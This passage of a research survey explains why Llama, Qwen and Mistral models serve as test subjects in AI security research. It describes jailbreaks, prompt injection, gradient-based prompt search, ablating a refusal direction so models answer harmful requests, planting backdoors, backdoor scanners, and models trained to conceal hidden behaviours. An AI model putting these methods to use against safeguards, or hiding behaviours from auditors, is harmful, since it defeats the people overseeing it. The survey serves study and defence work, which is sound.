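# Llama, Qwen and Mistral as test subjects in AI security research

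## Open-weight models and what a security study tests

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets through training. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, so that other people can download the model and run it on their own computers. Only the developer or a partner company holds the weights of a closed model, and outsiders use it by sending text to a service and getting text back.

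Researchers who study attacks on language models, and defences against them, often use open-weight models from three families: Llama, from the American company Meta; Qwen, from China's Alibaba; and the models of the French company Mistral. Many readers of this research care more about the commercial assistants and applications that people use every day. Whether a finding applies to those products depends on exactly what the researchers tested, and readers can learn less about that from a model's name than they might expect.

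### What a developer trains, and what it releases

The developer first pretrains the model by running it over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) reports that the smallest of the first Llama models was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the two largest on 1.4 trillion. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports more than 30 trillion for Llama 4. Pretraining produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because web pages contain plenty of lists of questions.

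Instruction tuning turns a base model into one that responds to requests. For Llama 4, Meta began with light training on example answers. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. A final light round pushed the model towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones. Meta added safety data at each stage. Most of a model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes from instruction tuning, so it matters a good deal whether a security study used the base model or the instruction-tuned one. A base model has few refusals for an attack to defeat. Developers often publish both versions, as Mistral did with Mistral Large 3.

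"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open-source". Open-source software comes with the source code, so anyone can inspect, change and rebuild the program. Weights are more like the finished program, because rebuilding a model also requires the training data and the code that ran the training. According to the European Open Source AI Index's entry *Mistral Large 3*, Mistral released the model's weights under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use, but provided no information about the data for either stage of training. Meta discloses a little more about Llama 4. *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, lists public data, licensed data, public posts from Instagram and Facebook, and people's conversations with Meta's assistant. These are only kinds of data, and nobody can search the data itself. A researcher who suspects that Llama 4 memorised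 a particular private message can download the whole model but cannot look up whether the message was in the training set.

### From a request to an answer

Suppose a shop runs a customer assistant on an open-weight model, and a customer types "Where is my parcel?" The shop's software puts a system prompt before the question. This prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to help customers with their orders and never reveal anything about other customers. A chat template then joins the system prompt and the question into the single string that the model receives, using fixed markers to show where the system prompt ends, where the user's text begins and where the answer should start.

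Templates differ between families and sometimes between versions of one family. Developers use the template during instruction tuning, so a researcher who omits it or gets it slightly wrong gives the model input in a format it wasn't tuned on. The template's markers are also the only thing in the input that separates the operator's words from the customer's, because the model processes the whole input as one sequence of tokens.

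From that sequence the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling settings determine how the software picks one of them. The best known setting is the temperature, T, which enters the formula for the probability of each token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At 0, by convention, it always picks the top token. The software adds the chosen token to the sequence, the model computes new scores, and these steps repeat until the model produces an end marker or the sequence reaches a length limit.

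This randomness can change the result of a security test. If one of the two candidates begins a refusal ("I'm sorry") and the other begins a helpful reply ("Sure"), the same prompt sent twice to the same weights can fail once and succeed once.

### Attacks, access and success rates

Four kinds of attack come up throughout this research. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in data the model processes, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. Training-data extraction makes a model reproduce text it memorised during training, such as somebody's phone number. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in the model by altering its training data or weights, and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

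People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. A customer who talks the shop's assistant into writing malware has jailbroken it. If a seller hides an instruction in a product description for the assistant to send the customer's address to the seller, that is prompt injection, and the customer is the victim.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can see every internal value the model computes while producing an answer. They can use this access to calculate how a small change to the prompt would shift the probability of a given reply, or to alter the model itself. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs, like a member of the public using a closed model. Because the terms describe the attack, a researcher who has downloaded a model can still attack it as a black box, perhaps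 to imitate the position of an ordinary customer.

Studies usually report their results as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

An attack success rate depends on what the researchers count as a success. One team may count every reply that lacks a stock refusal phrase, while another may count only replies that would help a criminal. The rate also depends on whether they count individual tries or whole requests. Suppose an attack works on 5% of single tries. If the researchers allow ten independent tries per request and count the request as broken when any one of them works, the rate for the same attack on the same model becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An attack success rate is therefore close to meaningless without its rule for success, and rates measured under different rules do not belong in one ranking.

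### The model and the service around it

A researcher who runs a model locally controls the weights, the template, the system prompt (or its absence) and the sampling settings. These stay fixed until the researcher changes them, so another team can in principle repeat the experiment exactly.

A production service, meaning a live system with real users, contains more than the model. It may have filters that check the text going in and out. Meta publishes two such tools separately from the Llama 4 models. Llama Guard is a language model that checks inputs and outputs against a safety policy, and Prompt Guard is a classifier that looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections. An attack on Llama 4 alone therefore tests the model without either tool.

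Services also connect models to other software. Mistral's feature list for Large 4, its current flagship, includes question answering over documents, built-in tools, and function calling, which lets the model request an action from an outside program. An operator can add a search index, a memory of earlier conversations, limits on how fast an account can send requests, logs that staff review, and rules for closing abusive accounts. Outsiders usually cannot see most of these parts, and the operator can change any of them quickly.

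On the day Meta offered the Llama 4 weights for download, it also began using the model in its Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram Direct. A jailbreak of the downloaded model tested one component of that assistant. Only tests of hosted systems can show how much the other components change the outcome.

Some arrangements fall in between. Researchers can build a local simulated deployment, a copy of an application with its own tools and filters, and attack it without touching a live system. Other companies host open-weight models and sell access to them. Their customers know the model's name but have to take the template, settings and exact weights on trust.

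### Three families

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 under a noncommercial licence, and only to researchers whose applications it approved. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 on much looser terms, though any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence (Fortune, 2023). Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has the same threshold, which excludes a few very large competitors but no universities. Llama 4, released in April 2025, is the latest Llama model, so a study from late 2026 that tests "Llama" is testing models at least a year and a half old. Meta has since released a larger open-weight model under a different name and licence (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

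Alibaba releases Qwen models in many sizes. The Qwen3.5 generation alone had eight open-weight models, the smallest with fewer than 1 billion parameters, according to *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*. Alibaba has changed course more than once on whether to release the weights of its flagship models. It had kept them closed since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. In August 2026 it announced Qwen3.8-Max and promised to release the weights the following week (Quartz, 2026), and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* confirms their release. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Less than three weeks later it released a much smaller Qwen4 model for anyone to download, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token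 context* (2026).

Mistral has tightened and loosened its licences more than once. Its first model, with 7 billion parameters, was released in September 2023 under Apache 2.0. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, was licensed for research and noncommercial use, terms that Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, judged less open than Meta's at the time. Large 3 returned to Apache 2.0. Large 4 has Mistral's own licence, adapted from the permissive MIT licence. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, describes it as free until the user starts selling model hosting.

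| Model | Released | Parameters (active per token) | Terms for the weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | Noncommercial research, by application | Meta |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 billion (17 billion) | Llama 4 Community License | Meta |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion (17 billion) | Llama 4 Community License | Meta |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | Open weights | Quartz |
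| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Closed | Stan |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | 35 billion (about 3 billion) | Apache 2.0 | TechNode |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | Research and noncommercial use | Willison |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | Apache 2.0 | European Open Source AI Index |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | About 1 trillion (49 billion) | Mistral's own licence | Cornelißen |

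The figures in parentheses belong to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the computer still has to hold all the weights. Memory usually determines whether a university group can run a model. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. Llama 4 Scout would need about 218 gigabytes, and Large 4 about 2,000. Meta's claim that Scout fits on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, assumes quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits Scout needs roughly 55 gigabytes, but quantization alters the model slightly and can change its behaviour.

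### One name, many checkpoints

A researcher always loads a checkpoint, which is one exact saved set of weights. A family name covers dozens of checkpoints, and a model's full name can cover several. For example, Qwen4-35B-A3B exists in its original form and in a separate 8-bit version that Qwen published on Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their weights. Qwen's listing there counts 57 billion parameters, apparently because the model has components besides the 35-billion-parameter language model.

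Under the Llama 4 licence, a developer who uses the model, or text it generated, to train or improve another model must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name before distributing it. A model with "Llama" in its name may therefore contain weights that Meta never trained, and its developer may have kept or removed refusals.

Mistral Large 4 is the clearest example of one name covering two checkpoints. Mistral opened a public preview through its own service on 6 October 2026, trained the model for three more weeks with reinforcement learning, and released the weights of the later version on 29 October. By Mistral's own figures, the score on a test of command-line work rose from 28% to 41% between the two versions, and the share of harmful cyber requests that the model refused rose from 95% to 97%. A security study might not have detected the two-point change in refusals, but a jailbreak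 rate measured on the preview in mid-October and one measured on the download in November are results for different weights.

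## Surveys of which models researchers use, and why

A model's name in a paper is weak evidence that the authors used the model in their research. They may have mentioned it while discussing other work, or acknowledged using it to improve their English. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) set out to count actual use in the full texts of 21.3 million scientific papers, up to June 2026.

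### Papers, downloads and derivatives

Dunivin's software first searched the texts for 159 model names from 98 families. Classifiers, which are small language models trained to sort passages, then checked the matches. One checked that an ambiguous name referred to the model, since a llama is also an animal and "solar" usually refers to the sun. Another checked whether the authors had used the model in their research, for example by training it, testing it or using it as a tool. A third removed statements disclosing that AI had helped the authors write. About half of the 339,787 papers that named a model remained after these steps, and 157,446 of those were dated between January 2023 and June 2026.

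The classifier that judged whether a passage showed a model being used matched another language model's labels on 89% of test passages. Because one passage is enough for a paper to count as using a family, a paper that mentions Llama thirty times gives the classifier thirty chances to be wrong. This may inflate the figures for much-discussed families, though probably not by enough to account for gaps of twenty points.

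Dunivin separates papers that use one family from papers that use several. Security studies often belong to the second group, because they compare models. In the first half of 2026, Qwen appeared in 62.1% of the 29,000 papers that used several families, Llama in 41.3% and Mistral in 12.1%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the average paper in this group used three or four families. OpenAI's GPT models were just ahead of Qwen, at 64.6%. Two years earlier, Llama had appeared in 58.7% of such papers and Mistral in 20.6%. Llama's share has fallen, but it still appeared in almost 12,000 of these papers in the first half of 2026. Among papers that used a single family, 22.0% used Qwen, 8.6% Llama and 0.8% Mistral.

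Downloads show a similar order. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open-weight models, mainly using Hugging Face figures. By March 2026, Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Llama models had 476 million. Mistral models had 124 million by January.

Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are models made by training an existing one further. New derivatives show which base model developers were choosing in a given month, whereas total downloads also include earlier choices. Mistral was the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024. Qwen had 69% by February 2026, when Meta was down to 11%. The default model for this kind of work changed twice in little more than two years, and Lambert and Brand treat the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024 as the turning point in the second change.

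Llama's share of new derivatives fell by three quarters from its peak, but among papers that use several model families, the share using Llama fell by less than a third between 2024 and 2026, partly because papers take time to write and publish. Two fifths of these papers still used Llama in 2026. Commercial users seem to have moved away faster still. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models on many companies' servers, Llama handled 37.4% of the traffic among the top ten open-weight models in January 2025 and had dropped out of the top ten by August. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, though, and its figures leave out companies that run Llama on their own machines.

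Download counts are also crude. Automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a laboratory that downloads a checkpoint once and attacks it for a year is counted once. The counts also exclude downloads from other platforms, such as China's ModelScope.

### Which studies need the weights

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) read papers to find out what researchers did with the models, which counts of this kind don't measure. Their report, *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers eight open-weight families, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and two generations of Qwen. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract.

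One survey found 258 papers, or 242 without duplicates, that used a model in a way that required its weights. About two thirds of these fine-tuned a model (trained it further on new examples). Just over a quarter examined a model's internal workings, and about as many compressed one to make it cheaper to run.

For comparison, Miller and her co-authors reviewed about 200 papers that named the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3. Researchers had used the models in 129 of them, and all 129 involved prompting (sending in text or images and studying the output) but no fine-tuning. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned a closed model, all through OpenAI's service.

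These figures show what researchers use weights for, but not how often they need them, because Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open-weight model. That is a large omission for security research, where many attacks don't require weights. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review paper) by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compares 34 jailbreak attacks, only six of which require the target's weights. By contrast, 12 of the 20 defences it compares need white-box access, mostly because the defender retrains the model or changes how it selects words.

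Researchers need open-weight models for much of the work on defences and a smaller part of the work on attacks. They could use a closed model for most jailbreaks, so those who download a Llama model must have some other reason.

### Model lists in jailbreak papers

Neither Dunivin's survey nor CSET's separates security research from other work. Computer science is the main topic of 71% of the papers in which Dunivin found several model families, but it includes much more than attacks and defences. Nobody seems to have published a full count of the models that security researchers test. In another *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 272 papers on jailbreaks and related subjects, which could be used for such a count. They classified the papers by type of attack, defence and weakness, and last updated the collection in May 2026.

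Without a count of which models researchers use, this section relies on the model lists in individual papers. Both reviews ran their own experiments. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial jailbreak prompts so that the models would refuse real ones more reliably. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) combines existing attacks. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (October 2026) presents an attack that uses a second model's feedback to succeed with fewer queries.

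| Study | Llama models tested | Qwen models tested | Mistral models tested | Closed models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* | Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna-7B (derived from Llama) | None | None | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | None | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-235B-A22B | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Five, including Qwen2.5-Max |
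| Hong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | Five |
| *Diagnose Before You Refine* | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | None | Three |

These five papers are not a representative sample, but their choices of models overlap. Most of the open-weight models in the table have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and several are among the most downloaded of that size. According to Lambert and Brand, in May 2026 the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B ranked first and second in downloads on Hugging Face among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B v0.2 ranked fifth.

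The models are also old. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from the summer and autumn of 2024, yet *Diagnose Before You Refine* tests them two years later alongside closed models from 2026. Comparing its open-weight and closed results therefore means comparing model generations as well as kinds of access. Scientists in general use even older models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers in every field it studied typically used models at least three years older than the paper, though that figure includes image models and other non-language models.

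Dunivin counts a model as used whether it serves as a tool or a test subject, so the 12.1% for Mistral probably includes many papers in which nobody attacked a Mistral model. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, for example, the Mistral model Mixtral-8x7B writes the attack prompts, but none of the eight targets is a Mistral model. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* uses a judge based on a Mistral model to help decide whether an attack has worked. Dunivin's figures for Qwen and Llama probably also include many papers that used those models only as tools.

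### Memory and money

Liu and colleagues explain in an appendix why they chose Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2. They cite the models' popularity and the low cost of training them, and say the selection helps with comparability and reproducibility. Their supporting figures seem doubtful. They credit the two Llama generations with "over 500k" downloads, but Lambert and Brand put the whole Llama family at 324 million within days of the paper's date. They also say, without a source, that Qwen2.5 cuts the memory needed for training by 35%. Their reasons are still plausible, and the case for small models is easy to check with arithmetic.

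The memory that the weights take up depends on their number and on the bits stored for each:

memory for the weights in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | 80 GB cards needed | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 4 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 35 GB | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 500 GB | 7 |

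These figures are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Fine-tuning usually takes several times as much memory as running the model. A single data-centre card has room for all of this with an 8-billion-parameter model, and at 4 bits the model's weights would fit on many gaming cards. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 would take up most of an eight-card server even at 4 bits.

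Most of the open-weight models in the CSET review have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Within that range, people favour the smaller models. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had been downloaded 152 million times by May 2026, seven times as often as the 70-billion-parameter model of the same generation. A model can also be too large for researchers to benefit from its open weights. Hong and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 as a black box, alongside the closed models, although anyone may download it. Their reason may have been practical, since few university groups could run it.

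Money is a less clear-cut reason than memory. A researcher who only wants to prompt a model can use a closed one without a graphics card, and Miller and colleagues note that closed models are often more convenient for this. But closed services generally charge by the token, and attack research involves many failed attempts, each of which adds to the bill. The main experiment by Hong and colleagues tested 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence with 100 harmful requests each. This produced 166,200 answers, and some of the attacks need many queries to produce one. The five models they ran with white-box access accounted for 1,050 of the combinations.

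A group that already owns a graphics card can repeat such runs for little more than the price of electricity. *Diagnose Before You Refine* also uses three closed models (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-4.1-mini) from the cheaper end of their developers' ranges, which suggests that budget influenced that choice too.

### Repeating and comparing results

Hong and colleagues say that a locally run experiment can be replayed exactly if the random seed, generation settings, hardware and software all stay the same. They describe their results for hosted models as "timestamp-anchored measurements", meaning readings taken on a particular day. If the provider later alters or withdraws the model, no one can repeat the experiment. The terms of access can also change. While Miller and colleagues were working on their review, OpenAI changed its fine-tuning service twice and halved the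 amount of training data a customer could upload.

This advantage depends on careful reporting. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), which sets out common pitfalls in security research on language models, recommends that authors report the exact version of a downloaded model and its level of quantization. If they write only "Llama 3 8B", other researchers can still get the model but won't know which version or quantization to run.

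Comparing results with earlier work leads researchers to use the same checkpoints. Someone who invents an attack has to show that it beats existing ones, and the simplest way is to run it on the models that earlier papers used. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* justifies using Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on the grounds that they are highly influential and widely adopted. Each paper that chooses models this way makes them more attractive to later researchers. Readers can't easily tell whether researchers chose a model for comparability or out of habit, and the researchers may not always know either.

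Hong and colleagues argue that two results on the same checkpoint are comparable only if the attack settings, the set of harmful requests, any defence and the judge also match. They found that an attack's success varied with the assistant model that helped write its prompts.

Relying on the same models also narrows what a field learns. In *2025 Open Models Year in Review*, Brand and Lambert (2025) note that many academic experiments run on Qwen models and warn that the results might not reproduce on others, though they give no measurements. The worry is reasonable, because a method tuned on one family may owe part of its success to that family's peculiarities. *Chasing Shadows* illustrates the resulting mistake with a paper that tests an attack on a small Llama model and then claims that it works on GPT.

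Model choice also varies with where researchers work. Dunivin looked at papers that used a single model family and adjusted for date and research field. In 2026, papers from Chinese institutions had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model, against 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Openness alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Chinese institutions didn't favour other open-weight models. Language, professional contacts and easy access to local platforms are likelier explanations, though Dunivin's data can't separate them. The data are also incomplete for the papers most relevant to this comparison, because Dunivin could establish an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone.

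### Permission to attack

Anyone who attacks a closed model does so on a company's servers and under its terms of service. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five banned abuse of the platform, which often included breaching the guardrails, as a jailbreak does. The terms differed widely in detail, and Google's were hard to find. Companies also revise their terms at irregular intervals, so a project may fall out of compliance before it ends.

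A researcher who breaks a provider's terms of use risks losing access to the model and being unable to finish the experiment. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. It summarises an assessment of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

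The brief proposes a safe harbour, a promise by a company not to punish people who test its systems in good faith. Some companies already had narrower safe harbours, which protected security research but not research on safety and trustworthiness, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. This distinction is hard to apply to jailbreaks. Stealing another customer's data through a chatbot is plainly a security matter, but getting the chatbot to write something dangerous could count as either security or safety. The institute also noted that Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

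That assessment dates from 2024. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with people who look for flaws in their systems, launched a standard legal framework for good-faith AI research (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). It gives companies and researchers shared wording for what a tester may do. Presumably it helps only where the system's owner has adopted it, since HackerOne cannot authorise an attack on somebody else's servers.

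For researchers sending a modest number of prompts through a paid account, these rules seem to be more of a nuisance than a barrier. Xu and colleagues tested five closed models, Hong and colleagues another five, and *Diagnose Before You Refine* three, though some of these researchers may have had permission. Liu and colleagues, who explain their choice of model most fully, don't mention legal risk.

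The reasons for testing on a local copy are stronger when the target is a complete application with real customers. A researcher who plants a malicious instruction in a live shop's product listings can't be sure that only a test account will come across it. If the attack works, the application may send a stranger's address to the wrong person, and that stranger has no say in the test even if the model's developer has agreed to it. On a local copy, the researcher can make up all the customers.

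## Experiments that need the weights

A downloaded model costs little to use, makes experiments easy to repeat and frees researchers from a provider's terms, but they could do much of the same work on a closed model. Other experiments need numbers that closed services don't send to customers, or change the model in ways that no provider offers.

### Searching for prompts with gradients

Someone who writes jailbreaks by hand reads each reply and guesses what to change next. A researcher with the weights can replace much of the guessing with calculation. They choose an answer y that the attack should produce, consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, and look for a prompt x that makes the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

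L(x) = −log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss, computed with natural logarithms, falls from 6.9 to 0.7 as the model's probability of giving the answer rises from one in a thousand to one in two.

Testing every possible change to the prompt would take too long. If the search may alter twenty tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to replace one token. The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the model's input, gives a rough estimate of how each replacement would affect the loss, all in a single calculation. The estimates are rough because gradients are accurate only for very small changes, and replacing one token with another is a larger change. The search therefore runs the model on promising candidates to see which actually lower the loss.

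The last step of the model's computation shows why the gradient requires the weights. Just before the model scores the vocabulary, it holds a list of numbers h. The score of token i is zᵢ = wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is a list of weights belonging to that token. At a temperature of 1, the gradient of the loss for a wanted token k is:

∂(−log pₖ) / ∂h = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ − wₖ

This formula includes the weights of every token in the vocabulary. To get from h back to the prompt, the researcher repeats the calculation for each earlier layer, using that layer's own weights and internal values. A customer who receives only text has none of these. They could try to estimate the gradient by varying the prompt and recording how the probability of the chosen answer changes, but the model would have to report that probability. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett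 and colleagues (2026) knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both long outdated, that reported probabilities for tokens the user chose.

The best-known attack that needs a model's weights is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. The prompts it generates sometimes work on commercial models too. On a downloaded model, GCG is mainly useful as a demanding test of defences, because it finds weaknesses that a fixed list of attack prompts can miss.

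### Locating refusal inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations for every token, usually several thousand per token. Anyone running the model can record the activations, or overwrite them and see what happens to the output.

To find where a model represents refusal, researchers run it on requests that it refuses and on harmless requests that it answers. They average the activations at one chosen position for each group and subtract:

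r = mean activation (refused) − mean activation (answered)

The result is a direction in activation space. If this direction controls refusal, adding it to the model's activations should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in this way.

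In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction is enough to account for refusal. They used Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-2-9B, with eleven sets of prompts. Some sets contained harmful requests, while others contained questions with missing information or tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each set gave a different direction. On Gemma, the typical cosine similarity between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

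Yet adding almost any of them had the same effect. Joad and colleagues chose 200 test prompts so that each unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Llama refused all 200 when the hate-speech direction was added. The choice of direction mostly affected how the models worded their refusals, such as whether they cited the law or pointed out that they weren't human. The direction for incomplete questions was a clear exception, leaving Qwen's refusal rates almost unchanged at 50% and 47%.

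Removing directions gave less uniform results. Removing the direction computed from harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse turned 73.5% of Qwen's refusals of harmful requests into non-refusals, but only 32.9% of Llama's and 4.0% of Gemma's. Removing a direction computed from all eleven sets worked better on every model, converting 87.1% of refusals for Qwen, 69.5% for Llama and 81.1% for Gemma. Refusal seems to have a large shared component, but an attack or defence built on one narrow measurement of it may work on one model family and barely affect another.

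Activations can also explain why models that refuse an open-ended question about a hazardous subject will usually pick an answer when the same question is multiple-choice. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of almost 3,700 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, uses the multiple-choice format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When Llama processed open-ended questions that it usually refused, its activations had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless text.

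They then switched off the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to choosing the answer letter. The probability that Llama would begin a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off randomly chosen heads changed little. This is evidence that choosing a letter suppresses refusal, but 5% is still low, so something else must account for most of the effect. The evidence is weaker for Qwen because it refused few of the questions in either format. For security research, this means a WMDP score measures a model's knowledge but is almost no help in predicting whether the model would refuse.

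### Planting backdoors to test detectors

To measure how well a backdoor detector works, researchers need some models known to contain a backdoor and some presumed clean. They make the backdoored models themselves by fine-tuning a clean model on ordinary examples mixed with examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and they keep an untouched copy for comparison.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that looks for backdoors in language models. The team tested it on several poisoned models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Some produced a fixed hostile sentence whenever the trigger appeared, and others wrote insecure code. The team found that poisoned models memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. A poisoned model often reproduces those examples, including the trigger, when given only the opening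 markers of its chat template. The scanner collects this text, picks out recurring fragments and checks whether any fragment changes the model's attention and makes its output less random. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would be a nuisance on a site like Hugging Face, but it would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works less well on triggers that lead to varied outputs and cannot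 scan models available only through a provider's interface.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for hidden behaviours without relying on memorised examples. They train a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Hardly any of those prompts come near the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. When the researchers then run both models on other prompts, the activations differ most on those at or near the trigger.

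They tested this on four backdoors they had planted in Qwen2.5-7B and on poisoned models from other groups, including two Llama-2-7B checkpoints. For each model, the method ranked the same 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked. A score of 1 means the groups related to the backdoor came first. The method scored 0.88 and 0.91 on the Llama checkpoints, against 0.31 for a random order. It did much worse on a model whose trigger was one fixed string, scoring 0.40 against 0.17 for a random order. The two detectors seem to complement each other, since Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried Microsoft's method on one of their own backdoors.

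A detector's success also depends on how the researchers planted the backdoor. Yan, Mo and colleagues doubted that high scores on standard benchmarks would carry over to backdoors in the wild, so they varied the planting method in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it did not disclose when questioned. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. A real attacker can choose whichever method is hardest to detect, so detection rates on backdoors planted by researchers are probably higher than they would be against real attacks.

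### Training a defence into Llama

Researchers can use the same access to make a model harder to attack. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained Llama models to ignore prompt injections. Each training input x contains a user's instruction and a document, with an unrelated instruction hidden in the document. For instance, the user might ask for a summary of a hotel review that also contains a request for a poem. The original model supplies two answers: its summary of the clean review, which becomes the preferred answer y₊, and its poem, which becomes the rejected answer y₋. Training then minimises this loss:

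L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

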